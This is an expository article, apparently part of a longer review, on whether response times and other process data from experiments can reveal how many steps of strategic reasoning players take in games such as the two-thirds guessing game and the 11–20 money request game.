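# Response times and other process data as evidence of step-by-step reasoning in games

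## Levels of reasoning and why a choice does not reveal them

Game theorists and experimental economists often model strategic thinking as a short chain of steps. A player asks what the others will do, then what they expect her to do, and after a few such steps she chooses. Researchers mostly infer the number of steps from her choice. Some also collect process data, which are records of how a player reached her choice, such as how long she took, which options she tried on the screen before submitting one, and which payoffs she looked at. The question is whether these records can show, independently of the choice, that the reasoning took place.

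In a game, each person's payoff depends on what others do as well as on what she does. Her best response is the option with the highest payoff, given what she expects the others to do. In a Nash equilibrium, everyone's choice is a best response to the others' choices, so nobody can gain by changing only her own. People who play an unfamiliar game once, without feedback, often make choices that are far from equilibrium, and the step-by-step models began as attempts to describe what they choose instead.

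The best known of these is the level-k model, which Dale Stahl, Paul Wilson and Rosemarie Nagel introduced in the mid-1990s. A level-0 player does not think strategically; she picks at random or takes whatever option stands out. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. A player's level, which is a label that a researcher attaches to her choice, is easily confused with her depth of reasoning, which is the number of best-response steps she actually carried out.

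### The two-thirds guessing game

In the guessing game, which many papers call the beauty contest, each member of a group picks a number from 0 to 100. The player closest to two thirds of the group's average wins a fixed prize, and players who tie share it. If players may choose any number in that range, the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0. If anyone chooses a positive number, two thirds of the average is below the highest guess, so whoever made that guess would do better with a lower one.

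Level-k players choose numbers well above 0. Random guesses average 50, so a level-1 player chooses two thirds of 50, or 33. A level-2 player chooses 22 and a level-3 player chooses 15. In general, a level-k player chooses 50 × (2/3)^k, if we ignore the small effect of a player's own guess on the average.

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran the game with groups of 15 to 18 people. In the first round of her two-thirds sessions, the average guess was 36.73 and nobody chose 0. Almost half the guesses were close to 33 (30 to 37) or 22 (20 to 25). Across all her sessions, including those with other multipliers, only 6 to 10% of choices matched three or more steps. Guesses clustered roughly at the values level-k predicts for low levels, and this pattern made the model popular.

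Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, kept the reasoning steps of the level-k model but changed what players believe about each other. In the level-k model, a level-2 player thinks everyone else is level 1. In a cognitive hierarchy, a player who takes k steps thinks the others are a mixture of players who take 0 to k − 1 steps. The share of k-step players follows a Poisson distribution, f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!, where τ is the average number of steps. An earlier paper, *A cognitive hierarchy theory of one-shot games*, derives that shape from the idea that working memory makes each further step harder. Camerer and his co-authors found that an average of about 1.5 steps fits data from many games.

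The change of belief affects how a guess should be interpreted. With τ at 1.5, a two-step player expects 40% of the others to be at step 0 and 60% at step 1, so she expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses about 27. By the same calculation, a three-step player guesses about 24. A level-k researcher would label both players level 2.

### The 11–20 money request game

The guessing game is awkward for counting steps of reasoning because the arithmetic is fiddly and anyone who has heard of the equilibrium can choose 0 without working it out. Arad and Rubinstein (2012) designed a cleaner game in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20 shekels.

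The obvious request for someone who isn't thinking about the opponent is 20. The best response to 20 is 19, the best response to 19 is 18, and so on. Level 1's best response is 19 whether level 0 asks for 20 or picks at random.

The game has an equilibrium in which players randomise, but none in which each player settles on a single number. Asking for 19 instead of 20 gives up one certain shekel for a chance at 20 more, so the two requests are equally good when 5% of opponents ask for 20. Asking for 18 gives up two shekels, so 10% must ask for 19. Continuing down until the shares add up to 100% gives the third column of the table. The last column shows what 108 economics students in Tel Aviv did.

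| Request | Level | Equilibrium share | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 5% | 6% |
| 19 | 1 | 10% | 12% |
| 18 | 2 | 15% | 30% |
| 17 | 3 | 20% | 32% |
| 16 | 4 | 25% | 6% |
| 15 | 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 11 to 14 | 6 to 9 | 0% | 13% |

About three quarters of the students chose 17, 18 or 19, compared with 45% in equilibrium. Arad and Rubinstein then asked them to explain their choices in writing. Almost all of those who chose 17 to 19 described some version of undercutting, though the figure was 77% among those who chose 17. Students who chose 11 to 16 often said they had guessed, and none of those who chose 11 to 15 described five or more steps. So even in a game designed to make level-k reasoning as natural as possible, a request of 14 is labelled "level 6" when the student who made it was probably not reasoning in steps at all.

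### The circularity problem

Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier (2020), in *Cognitive sophistication and deliberation times*, explain why inferring levels of reasoning from choices alone is circular. A researcher who assumes that choosing 22 takes two steps will conclude that any player who chooses 22 took two steps. The claim that a higher level means more thought then cannot be proved wrong, because the choice is the only evidence of how many steps the player took. To avoid this problem, they timed the decisions.

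Several lines of thought can lead to the same number, so three players can all choose 33 for different reasons. A player might also reason by elimination in the guessing game. Two thirds of the average can never exceed 67, so she rules out every number above 67. If everyone does the same, she can rule out numbers above 44, and then those above 30. If she stops there and chooses the highest number left, her guess of 30 counts as level 1, even though she has worked through three rounds of reasoning about other people.

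Other players don't reason at all. Suppose, for illustration, that 45% of players pick a number at random from 0 to 100, 20% are true level-1 players who choose 33, and 6% are true level-2 players who choose 22. The remaining 29% are not counted here. A common scoring method, which Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier also used, assigns each guess to the nearest level, so guesses from 28 to 41 count as level 1 and guesses from 19 to 27 count as level 2.

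The level-1 range covers 14 of the 101 possible numbers, so 14/101 of the random players, or 6.2% of everyone, choose a number in it. True level-1 players are 20% of everyone, so about a quarter of the "level-1" group is random. The level-2 range covers 9 numbers and includes random players equal to 4% of everyone, while true level-2 players are only 6%. So 40% of the "level-2" group is random. The random share rises at higher levels because the share of true reasoners falls faster than the ranges narrow.

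Narrower ranges help somewhat. Nagel's reduce the random shares to about 15% and 31%, but they also leave out a player who does reason two steps but multiplies badly.

In Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier's guessing game, 38 of the 128 students guessed nearest level 1, 12 nearest level 2 and 11 nearest level 3, while 58 guessed too high for any of these levels. If all 58 were choosing uniformly at random, we should expect about 41 of the 70 students who guessed lower to have been choosing at random too. That estimate is probably too high. The 58 averaged about 65, whereas uniform guesses in that range would average 71, so some of them presumably had a reason for staying nearer the middle. Still, many of the lower guesses could be random, and we can't tell which from the choices alone.

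Even a player who reasons in steps may not reveal how many she can take. If she expects her opponent to stop at level 1, her best response is the level-2 choice, however many further steps she could manage. Arad and Rubinstein concluded that their students stopped at 17 because they didn't expect others to take more than two steps. A variant of their game supports this. In it, a request of 20 also won the bonus against a request of 11, which made 20 more attractive. The share asking for 19 rose from 12% to 47%, and the share asking for 17 fell from 32% to 10%. Arad and Rubinstein had assigned the versions at random, so it is unlikely that one group was just worse at thinking ahead.

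Liu (2024), in *Level-k Reasoning, Cognitive Hierarchy, and Rationalizability*, proved that players with no limit on how deeply they can reason about each other will, except in special cases, behave exactly as the cognitive hierarchy model predicts if they have suitable beliefs about what types of opponent exist. We therefore can't tell from observed choices whether a player stopped reasoning because she ran out of capacity or because she saw no reason to go on.

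### When the choice implies nine steps

In *Noisy Introspection in the “11–20” Game*, Goeree, Louis and Zhang (2016) noticed that requests of 17, 18 and 19 in Arad and Rubinstein's data paid more on average than the safe 20. Players with only a rough sense of what pays would therefore favour those numbers even without working through a chain of best responses. To separate the two explanations, they rearranged the game, placing the amounts in ten boxes in a row and giving the bonus to a player whose box was immediately to the left of the opponent's.

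In the ordinary version, the boxes run from 11 on the left to 20 on the right, and the game is the same as before. In the "extreme" version, they run from 19 on the left down to 11, with 20 still at the far right. The chain of best responses is the same in both versions. Level 0 takes the box with 20, level 1 takes the box next to it, which holds only 11 in the extreme version, and level 9 takes the box at the far left, which holds 19. If people followed the chain, they would choose the same positions in both versions.

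A substantial fraction of players chose the 19, which makes them level-9 thinkers under the usual interpretation. When Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier repeated the game, between 25% and 33% of players chose one of the two leftmost boxes, which implies eight or nine steps of reasoning. In other experiments, almost nobody reasons past three steps.

A much simpler explanation is that taking the 19 gives up one point compared with the safe 20 and leaves some chance of a bonus. If the opponent is equally likely to pick any box, each box to the left of the 20 has a one in ten chance of winning 20 points, which is worth 2 points on average. The 19 is then worth 21, more than any other box. So the player who takes it is level 9 if we assume level 0 picks the 20, and level 1 if we assume level 0 picks at random, and we can't tell from the choice which assumption to make.

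Goeree and his co-authors proposed noisy introspection, a model in which players choose better options more often but don't always choose the best one. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(expected payoff / μ), where a larger μ means more noise, and players at each level expect those at the level below to choose noisily too. They fitted this model and several rivals to the ordinary game, then used them to predict choices in five variants. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 reproduces the observed frequencies exactly, noisy introspection scored 81 and the best version of level-k scored 60.

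The result doesn't refute step-by-step reasoning, because noisy introspection still has steps, but the rule that converts a box into a number of steps fails. However, quantal response equilibrium, a model with no levels, scored 79. It assumes that everyone is equally noisy and correctly anticipates the noise in others. If a model without steps predicts choices about as well as a model with them, choices are poor evidence of steps.

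### Does a level follow the person?

If a level reflects something stable about how a person thinks, it should carry over from one game to another. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015) tested this in *On the persistence of strategic sophistication* with 116 students at Ohio State University. Each student played four "undercutting" games, in which the usual way to win is to choose a number exactly one below the opponent's, and six two-person guessing games, in which each player tries to match a given multiple of the other's guess.

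In the undercutting games, a student received the same level in two different games 57.6% of the time, well above the 26.3% expected if levels were drawn at random. In the guessing games, the figure was 34.7%, against 31.1% by chance. Across the two families, it was 27.3%, slightly below the 29.4% expected by chance, so a student's level in one family was essentially no help in predicting her level in the other.

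Players' rankings by level did not carry over between the two types of game either. If Anne had a higher level than Bob in the undercutting games, she was slightly more likely to have a lower one in the guessing games. Scores on five short tests mostly failed to predict players' levels. The tests covered general intelligence, memory, reading emotions from photographs of eyes, resisting tempting wrong answers and avoiding a bad takeover bid.

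Perhaps the students weren't reasoning in steps in the guessing games, or perhaps they were, but took a different number each time. Georganas and his co-authors lean towards the view that people have many rules of thumb and that the setting determines which one they use. That view fits well with the difference between their results and those of an earlier experiment by Miguel Costa-Gomes and Vincent Crawford, which used the same kind of game. Only 14% of their students' guesses exactly matched a level's prediction, compared with 49% in the earlier experiment. Participants in the earlier experiment first had to pass a test on calculating best responses, which may have taught some of them the reasoning that the experimenters later found.

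A level-1 player thinks her opponent could choose any number, so a mistake lowers her expected payoff only slightly. The usual estimation method can therefore classify a guess as level 1 even when it is far from the exact level-1 number. Level 1 tends to come out as the most common type when this method is applied to random data, and it is also the most common type in many published studies.

### What an outside measure has to do

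The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence as how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. In the illustrative population, a true level-2 player is certain to guess between 19 and 27, while a player choosing at random does so with probability 9/101, so the likelihood ratio is about 11. But there are only 6 true level-2 players for every 45 random ones. Multiplying those odds by 11 gives about 1.5 to 1, or about a 60% chance that a player who guesses in this range is a true level 2.

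Now suppose she also took a long time, and that long times are twice as common among true level-2 players as among random ones (this number is invented too). The odds double to 3 to 1, and the chance rises from 60% to 75%. If long times were only 1.1 times as common, the chance would rise only to 62%.

A useful measure has to vary with the depth of reasoning, or the ratio will be close to 1. It also has to vary little with anything else. If confused players and slow readers take as long as careful reasoners, a long response time is not evidence of reasoning. Finally, the researcher has to record the measure independently of the choice. Multiplying the two ratios assumes conditional independence, meaning that among players of the same kind, response time and guess are unrelated. If the measure partly restates the guess, multiplying the ratios counts the same evidence twice.

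The outside evidence in these experiments has different weaknesses. Georganas and his co-authors tested students before they played, so the scores were independent of the choices, but the scores barely varied with level. The written explanations that Arad and Rubinstein collected bear directly on depth of reasoning, but students wrote them after choosing, on the back of the form with their answer. Someone who picked 17 on a hunch could easily have worked out the undercutting argument afterwards.

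## How steps of reasoning could turn into seconds

Response time runs from when the decision screen appears to when the player submits her choice. Any computerised experiment can record it, and more steps of thought ought to take longer, so it is an obvious candidate for an outside measure of depth. How well it works depends on what makes a player stop thinking and how long each step takes her. Economists and psychologists have modelled both, and a slow choice means different things in different models.

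### Deciding whether to take another step

Alaoui and Penta (2014), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, start from the idea that people may think harder when more is at stake. In their model, a player begins with an anchor, the option she would choose without any strategic thought. She then reasons as in the level-k model, working out at each step the best response to the option from the step before.

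Step k has a cost, c(k), which reflects how hard the step is for her, and a value, v(k), which depends only on the payoffs of the game. She takes another step as long as its value is at least its cost. Her depth of reasoning is therefore the smallest k for which

c(k) ≤ v(k) and c(k + 1) > v(k + 1).

The player looks only one step ahead. If the third step takes more effort than it is worth, she stops at two, even if the fourth would be easy and valuable. Alaoui and Penta defend this assumption by arguing that people don't know what they haven't yet thought about. They claim only that people behave as if they compared each step's effort with its value, not that anyone does this calculation in her head. In a later paper, *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Reasoning* (2022), they work out what has to be true of someone's reasoning for this description to fit.

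To get predictions out of the model, we need a number for v(k). Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier use the most that a player could gain by giving up her current plan for the best response, across everything her opponent might do:

v(k) = max over s of [π(BR(s), s) − π(s_(k−1), s)].

Here s is the opponent's choice, BR(s) is the best response to it, s_(k−1) is the player's plan after k − 1 steps, and π is the player's payoff. In the guessing game, every step is worth the whole prize, because one more step could turn a losing guess into the only winning one.

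In the 11–20 game, a player who plans to ask for 20 could gain 19 by thinking again, because if her opponent also asks for 20, asking for 19 earns her 19 + 20 = 39 instead of 20. Each later step is also worth 19 against an opponent with the same plan, and Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier use 19 throughout, although the formula gives slightly more from the third step on because the opponent might still ask for 20. Doubling the bonus to 40 raises the value of each step to 39.

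A bigger bonus doesn't change the chain of best responses, so Alaoui and Penta assume that it also doesn't change how hard each step of reasoning is. They call two games with the same options and the same chain "cognitively equivalent", and they compare depth of reasoning only between such games. Chess for high stakes gives people more reason to think than the 11–20 game for low stakes, but each step is also much harder, so we can't use the model to predict in which game they will take more steps.

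### Adding up the steps

Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier extended the model to response times by assuming that the total is the sum of the times for the individual steps. If step k takes τ_k seconds, and this may depend on the value of the step, a player who takes K steps needs

T = τ_1(v(1)) + τ_2(v(2)) + … + τ_K(v(K)).

They derive four predictions:

1. If two games are cognitively equivalent, a player takes at least as many steps in the one where steps are worth more.
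2. Within a game, choices that require more steps take longer.
3. If the time for a step doesn't depend on its value, raising the value of reasoning either lengthens the total time or leaves it unchanged.
4. If steps get quicker as their value rises, a choice that requires a given number of steps takes less time when the steps are worth more.

The third and fourth predictions rest on rival assumptions, and Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier favour the second assumption, partly because of their own experiment. Psychologists have known for over a century that people choose faster between options that are far apart than between options that are nearly the same, and economists find the same with money. Chabris, Schuldt, Taubinsky and colleagues (2009) asked people to make 27 choices between two payments at different dates. A model in which people decide faster when the gap in value is larger explained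 54% of the variation in average decision time. If each step of reasoning is a comparison between the current plan and a new one, a step with a lot to gain should be quick.

Suppose, for illustration, that step k takes a player 6k units of effort, measured in the same units as the bonus, and that a step worth v takes her 120/v seconds. With the bonus of 20, each step is worth 19. She takes three steps, which require 6, 12 and 18 units of effort, and stops because the fourth would require 24. Each step takes about 6.3 seconds, for a total of about 18.9 seconds. With the bonus of 40, each step is worth 39, so she continues to the sixth step, which requires 36. Each step now takes only about 3.1 seconds, so she completes twice as many steps in nearly the same total time, about 18.5 seconds.

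The two totals are so close because step time in this example is inversely proportional to value. Six steps would take about 26 seconds if step time were inversely proportional to the square root of value instead, and 9 seconds if it were inversely proportional to the square. So people who respond faster when the stakes are higher may still be reasoning more deeply.

The experimenter can't easily check which case she is in, because she observes only the total time. To work out the time per step, she needs to know the number of steps, and without other process data she has to infer that number from the choice. This is the circularity problem again, but milder, because the second prediction can still fail. If players who choose 22 in the guessing game are no slower than players who choose 33, something is wrong with the idea that 22 takes an extra step.

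### When the choice understates the thinking

The second prediction assumes that a player's choice comes from the last step she took. In Alaoui and Penta's model, that is true if she thinks her opponent reasons more easily than she does. She then plays at her own limit, because she can't respond to reasoning she hasn't done herself. But if she expects a less sophisticated opponent, she may use fewer steps than she has taken, as Arad and Rubinstein's students may have done.

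This could make response time more useful than the choice, because players who reason different numbers of steps can make the same choice. With the bonus of 40 in the example above, a player who reasons two steps and asks for 18 takes about 6 seconds. A player who reasons six steps, decides that her opponent will stop at one step, and also asks for 18 takes 18.5 seconds, about three times as long.

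For response time to show how many steps a player can manage, players have to think as far as the stakes justify and only then consider who they are playing. Alaoui and Penta assume this in their model, where the opponent affects a player's choice but not how far she reasons. The assumption seems doubtful as a description of what people do. Someone who expects a naive opponent might well skip the later steps, and then her response time would be as short as that of a player who couldn't manage them.

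Differences in ability create another difficulty. A player who finds reasoning easier has lower costs, so she takes more steps, but she may also take each one faster, or slower if she is more thorough. Suppose steps cost an able player 4k instead of 6k. With the bonus of 20, she takes four steps where the first player took three. If each step takes her about 4.7 seconds, both players finish in 18.9 seconds. Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier therefore make no prediction about whether more able players take longer.

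Later steps may also take less effort. Alaoui and Penta allow for a player who works through two or three rounds, sees that the pattern repeats, and can then do further rounds with almost no effort. In the guessing game, such a player guesses 0. Her depth in their notation is infinite, but she doesn't take infinitely long, so her later steps can't each add a similar number of seconds.

### Slow because the options are close

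Psychologists usually explain response times with evidence-accumulation models, which don't involve steps of reasoning. In these models, a person gathers noisy evidence about her options until it reaches a threshold, and then chooses. In *The process of choice in games*, Coricelli, Polonio and Vostroknutov describe the standard version for two options as a random walk between two barriers, one for each option. The walk drifts towards the better option, and does so faster when the difference in value is larger.

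In symbols, the evidence after t seconds is X_t = μt + σB_t, where μ is the drift towards the better option, σ is the amount of noise and B_t is a standard random walk in continuous time. If the barriers lie at a distance a on either side of the starting point, then

- the chance of choosing the better option is 1 / (1 + e^(−2aμ/σ²)), and
- the average time is (a/μ) × tanh(aμ/σ²).

Suppose the barriers are far enough apart that a choice between two equally good options takes 10 seconds on average. If the drift is strong enough for the player to pick the better option 98% of the time, she takes 4.8 seconds on average. With a quarter of that drift, she takes 9.2 seconds and picks the better option only 73% of the time. In the second case she follows the same process for longer because the options are harder to tell apart, without reasoning any more deeply.

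The same thing could easily happen in the 11–20 game. Given what Arad and Rubinstein's students chose, a request of 20 earned 20 shekels, 19 earned 20.2 on average, 18 earned 20.4 and 17 earned 23. A player with a rough sense of these payoffs would take longer to choose between 18 and 19 than between 17 and 19, even if she had never thought about a chain of best responses. If she hesitated for a long time and then chose 18, a researcher who assumed the step model would count the hesitation as extra reasoning.

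Accumulation models also give a reason to doubt that steps get quicker as the stakes rise. Higher stakes can make the difference between two plans more obvious, which speeds up the comparison. But they also increase the loss from a mistake, which is a reason to set the barriers further apart and gather more evidence. The fourth prediction holds only if the first effect is stronger, which the step model doesn't guarantee.

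People who take longer don't necessarily choose better. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015) distinguishes between two situations. If an experimenter interrupts people at random moments, those interrupted later have gathered more evidence, so they choose more accurately. If people decide for themselves when to stop, as players do when they can submit a choice whenever they like, they may stop early when the evidence is clear, so the faster choices can be the more accurate ones. In the experiments the paper cites, slower choices were more accurate when people had an incentive to be fast, and faster choices were more accurate under normal conditions.

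Accumulation models also face objections. Coricelli and colleagues report one based on tasks in which people guess someone's job, and his appearance points to one answer while the statistics point to another. People take longer when the two cues conflict, even if the options are no harder to tell apart. A player who feels torn between a safe request of 20 and a clever request of 17 may be slow for the same reason. Her hesitation would then not be a sign of extra steps or of options that are close in value.

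### Giving up on hard problems

In all the models so far, a player who faces a harder comparison takes longer. Gonçalves (2026) shows in *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity* that this depends on whether she adjusts to the difficulty. He measures a problem's complexity by its noise-to-signal ratio, σ/μ. If the player doesn't adjust, her response time rises with complexity. If she sees in advance how complex the problem is and adjusts optimally, she takes longest on problems of medium complexity. She answers very simple problems quickly because the answer is soon clear, and very complex ones quickly because thinking about them isn't worth the effort.

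The 2024 version of the paper gives the full derivation. Each second of thought reduces the player's payoff by a constant amount, and she stops when her confidence in one of the options reaches a threshold. Simplifying a problem affects her time in two ways. She learns more per second, so it is worth aiming for higher confidence, which takes longer. But she also reaches any given level of confidence sooner. The first effect is stronger for very complex problems, and the second for simple ones.

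When the two options are equally likely to be the better one and a mistake costs the same either way, the solution simplifies to

M(μ/σ)² = L + sinh L.

M is the number of seconds of thinking that a correct choice is worth to the player. She stops when her log-odds of being right reach L, so her accuracy is 1/(1 + e^(−L)) and her average time is (L/2) × (σ/μ)² × tanh(L/2). The table shows the results when M is 100. In the last column, she always uses the amount of evidence that suits the middle problem, and complexity rises because the signal gets weaker.

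| Noise-to-signal ratio | Accuracy if she adjusts | Time if she adjusts | Time if she doesn't adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 2.6 seconds | 4.2 seconds |
| 4 | 89% | 13.4 seconds | 13.4 seconds |
| 16 | 55% | 2.4 seconds | 17.6 seconds |

The player who adjusts spends about the same time on the easiest problem as on the hardest, though she nearly always gets the easiest right and does little better than chance on the hardest. It makes sense for her to give up on the hardest problem, because she would have to think for about 214 seconds to be 89% sure of the answer, and a correct choice is worth only 100 seconds of thinking.

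A bigger reward would keep people working longer on any given problem. But Bronnikov and Tsakas (2025), in *A robust measure of complexity*, prove that for any task on which people find it worthwhile to gather information, some more complex task leads to less effort at every size of reward. The more complex task in their proof is harder and also leaves people more uncertain at the start.

### Comparing more and less able players

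Gonçalves also derives that greater ability has the same effect as a stronger signal, because a more able person finds mental effort less taxing and so exerts more of it. In effect, she is solving a simpler problem than a less able player. If her signal is twice as strong and each second of thinking is equally taxing, she takes 0.8, 7.2 and 8.5 seconds on the three problems in the table, compared with 2.6, 13.4 and 2.4 seconds for the less able player.

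The able player is faster on the first two problems and more than three times slower on the hardest, where she gets 68% right instead of 55%. So a researcher who took speed as a sign of ability would rank the players correctly on the easier problems and backwards on the hardest. Taking slowness as the sign would reverse both results. Gonçalves compares this to exams, where students who hand in their papers early tend to have done either very well or very badly.

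In a game, the fast players could likewise be a mixture of people who saw the answer at once and people who saw no way to begin. Their choices partly separate the two groups. For example, someone who guesses 22 after five seconds probably isn't in the same group as someone who guesses 71 just as quickly.

Response time could even be more useful if some people give up early. In the illustrative population of the guessing game, 40% of the "level-2" guesses came from people choosing at random. If most of those people gave up quickly, long times would be much more common among the true level-2 players and so would be good evidence of reasoning. If they were confused and kept staring at the screen, long times would be weak evidence of reasoning, or even evidence against it.

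The argument that players give up early is weaker when they can't tell how hard the problem is. Someone who has never seen the guessing game may think it is trivial, start on it, and only later find that it is hard. Gonçalves accepts that people often learn how complicated a problem is while trying to solve it. Real players' times presumably fall between the table's two time columns, and where they fall will differ from game to game.

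Because response time is ambiguous, Gonçalves proposes measuring complexity by paying people a little extra for choosing one of the options and seeing how far their choices shift. Choices shift more when the problem is more complex, because people who are unsure which option is better need less incentive to switch. They also shift more among less able people. This method doesn't use timing, and it measures how hard a problem is for people, not how many steps they took.

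### Evidence from reasoning tests

Reasoning tests have right answers, which makes it easier to tell whether slow responses are good or bad. In *Sometimes More Is Better, and Sometimes Less Is Better*, Becker, Schmitz and colleagues (2016) gave 478 people in Germany an online test with 38 puzzles. Each puzzle showed a three-by-three grid of geometric symbols with the last cell empty, and people had to work out the rules behind the grid and build the missing cell by clicking on symbols. The puzzles in the analysis ranged from one rule in the easiest to four in the hardest, because Becker and colleagues left out the two puzzles with five rules.

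They then estimated how the chance of a correct answer changed with the time a person took. The estimate is negative if faster answers were more often correct and positive if slower answers were.

| Rules in the puzzle | Link between time and accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.29 |
| 2 | −0.09 |
| 3 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.33 |

Whether fast or slow answers were more accurate also depended on the person. On puzzles with one rule, fast answers were more accurate for everyone. On puzzles with two or three rules, slow answers were more accurate for less able people, and fast answers for more able people. With four rules, slow answers were more accurate for both groups. Averaged over all puzzles and people, time and accuracy were not significantly linked, so a researcher who looked only at the average would have concluded that time was uninformative.

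This fits Gonçalves's model fairly well. On hard puzzles, people who gave up early would answer quickly and get it wrong, while people who persisted would take longer and be right more often. Becker and colleagues prefer an explanation closer to the step models. They suggest that when a puzzle overloads people's working memory, they have to deal with one rule at a time, which takes longer but gives them a better chance of solving it. The data can't distinguish between the two explanations, since both imply that slower answers to hard puzzles are more often right.

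How Becker and colleagues selected their data may have affected how strongly the sign changed. People had 90 seconds for each puzzle, and the researchers dropped the 6% of attempts that ran to the limit because most were probably unfinished. Most of those attempts would have counted as wrong, so dropping them makes slow answers look more accurate, presumably most of all on the hard puzzles. The researchers also excluded 368 of the 846 people who started the test for skipping at least one puzzle. If Gonçalves is right, this probably had the opposite effect, because people who abandon hard problems would have strengthened the pattern.

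In strategic games, unlike these puzzles, the best choice depends on what other people do, so an experimenter can't simply mark an answer right or wrong. The same game can also be easy for one player and hard for another, and there is no reason to expect a long response time to mean the same thing for both.

### What each model implies about a slow choice

Some of the models could be true at the same time. A player could take several steps, settle each one by accumulating evidence, and give up when the next step looked hopeless. But the models support different conclusions from the same long response time.

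| Model | What a long response time suggests | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that take a fixed time | More steps of reasoning | Players may differ in speed, or may see the pattern and skip ahead |
| Steps that get quicker as their value rises (Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier) | More steps, if the game and the stakes are the same | Times can't be compared across different stakes |
| Steps combined with beliefs about the opponent (Alaoui and Penta) | Possibly more steps than the choice implies | Players who expect a naive opponent may not think as far as they could |
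| Evidence accumulation with a fixed threshold | Options that are close in value, or weak evidence | Time gives no count of steps |
| Evidence accumulation when the player sees the complexity and adjusts (Gonçalves) | A problem of middling difficulty for that player | A short time can mean that the problem was very easy or that she gave up |

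## Response times in guessing games, money-request games and chess

The models differ on what a slow choice means, so we need data on how long people take when they can decide at their own pace. In most of the experiments, players who make higher-level choices take longer. But the extra time is small compared with how much response times vary from person to person, and thinking longer doesn't always go with doing better.

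### Sorting choices by how long they take

Ariel Rubinstein, who co-designed the 11–20 game, collected response times from thousands of people when few economists did. The data for *Instinctive and Cognitive Reasoning* (2007) came mostly from a website where teachers set their students short games before class. The payoffs were imaginary, and the students didn't know that the site was timing them. Timing began when the server received the request for the problem, so the times include reading the question.

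In the guessing game, 2,423 students guessed 36.2 on average, almost exactly the average Nagel had found. The table shows how long they took to make some of the guesses.

| Guess | Share of students | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| 51 to 100 | 20% | 70 seconds |
| 50 | 16% | 70 seconds |
| 33 or 34 (level 1) | 11% | 113 seconds |
| 22 (level 2) | 4% | 157 seconds |
| 14 or 15 (level 3) | 2% | 84 seconds |
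| 0 or 1 (equilibrium) | 11% | 91 seconds |

Up to level 2, each additional step of reasoning is associated with about 43 more seconds of response time. But students who chose 14 or 15, which take three steps to reach, responded faster than those who chose 33. Only 47 students chose 14 or 15, and perhaps few of them had worked through all three steps.

The 8% of students who chose 20, 21, 23, 24 or 25 were faster than those who chose 22, with a median time of only 80 seconds. Nagel had counted everyone from 20 to 25 as taking two steps, but Rubinstein concluded that the students who chose 22 had little in common with the rest of that group. But a player who chooses exactly 22 has probably multiplied by two thirds twice, so she may have spent some of the extra time on arithmetic rather than on thinking about other people.

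Gill and Prowse (2022) report in *Strategic Complexity and the Value of Thinking* that, in a one-round guessing game run by Coibion, Gorodnichenko, Kumar and colleagues (2020), people who thought for at least 20 seconds clustered on the exact level-k numbers, such as 33 and 22. A minimum response time therefore seems to be a good way to screen out people who pick a number without much thought, but it doesn't separate level 1 from level 2, since both groups pass.

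In another of Rubinstein's games, one option survives if both players keep deleting options that no sensible player would choose. Students who chose it took a median of 161 seconds, about twice as long as those who chose either of the other two popular options. But response times didn't indicate how far the other students had reasoned. One of those two options is deleted earlier than the other, so students who stopped reasoning early should have chosen it, and chosen it faster. Those who chose it were slightly slower, at 83 seconds against 76.

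### From slow choices to thoughtful people

In *A Typology of Players* (2016), Rubinstein used response times to classify people. In each of ten games, he compared the median time for each action with the median for all players of that game. He called actions with a shorter median time instinctive and those with a longer one contemplative. To check these labels, he showed 17 graduate students the two groups of actions in each game, without saying which was which. A clear majority picked the faster group as more instinctive in seven of the games, and the students were about evenly split in the other three.

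A person's contemplative index is the share of games in which she chose a contemplative action. It doesn't depend on her own response time, so someone who consistently chooses contemplative actions has a high index even if she chooses them quickly.

Rubinstein then tested whether a person's index in nine games predicted her choice in the tenth. In eight of the ten games, the correlation was between 0.05 and 0.15, and in the other two it was about 0.01. The average was 0.09. If half of all players had a high index and half chose the contemplative action, a correlation of 0.09 would mean that 54.5% of the high-index players chose it, compared with 45.5% of the low-index players.

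The index can be related to people's choices even in games where response time is not. Among people offered $10 out of $100 by another player, those who accepted took 25 seconds and those who refused took 24. But 68% of those with an index above 0.4 accepted, compared with 49% of the rest. In the game of chicken, where each player does best by standing firm if the other gives way, neither response time nor the index was related to the choice.

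In 2013, he had also tried ranking people by speed alone. According to Gill and Prowse's summary, faster answers contained more mistakes but were no more likely to conflict with standard theories of choice, such as expected utility. In the ten games, a person's speed rank had an average correlation of 0.07 with contemplative choices, so it predicted them slightly worse than the index did.

Both measures predict choices weakly. The index is also limited as evidence of reasoning because it uses the typical response time for an action, so everyone who chooses that action gets the same label. It would label a player contemplative even if she chose 22 because it was her birthday.

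### Five seconds per level

Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier timed individual players under more controlled conditions, in a laboratory in Cologne. The players were 128 students, none of whom studied economics or psychology. They played a series of 11–20 games, then one guessing game against everyone in their session for a €12.50 prize. They worked at their own pace and did not learn any results until the end.

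Afterwards, the students took a seven-question reflection test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. They also answered four questions about themselves, such as their age and field of study. The time they took on these four questions measured how quickly they used the computer.

In the guessing game, the best-fitting line for the 126 students who didn't choose an equilibrium number was

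time in seconds = 17.9 + 5.0 × level.

A level-0 guess took about 18 seconds on average and a level-3 guess about 33. Each additional level added 5.0 seconds, and still added 4.5 after adjusting for test scores, gender, computer speed and attitude to strategic uncertainty. Longer times at higher levels are what we would expect if higher levels involve more steps, and the result could have been different, so it is evidence for the step model. But level explained only about 15% of the variation in time.

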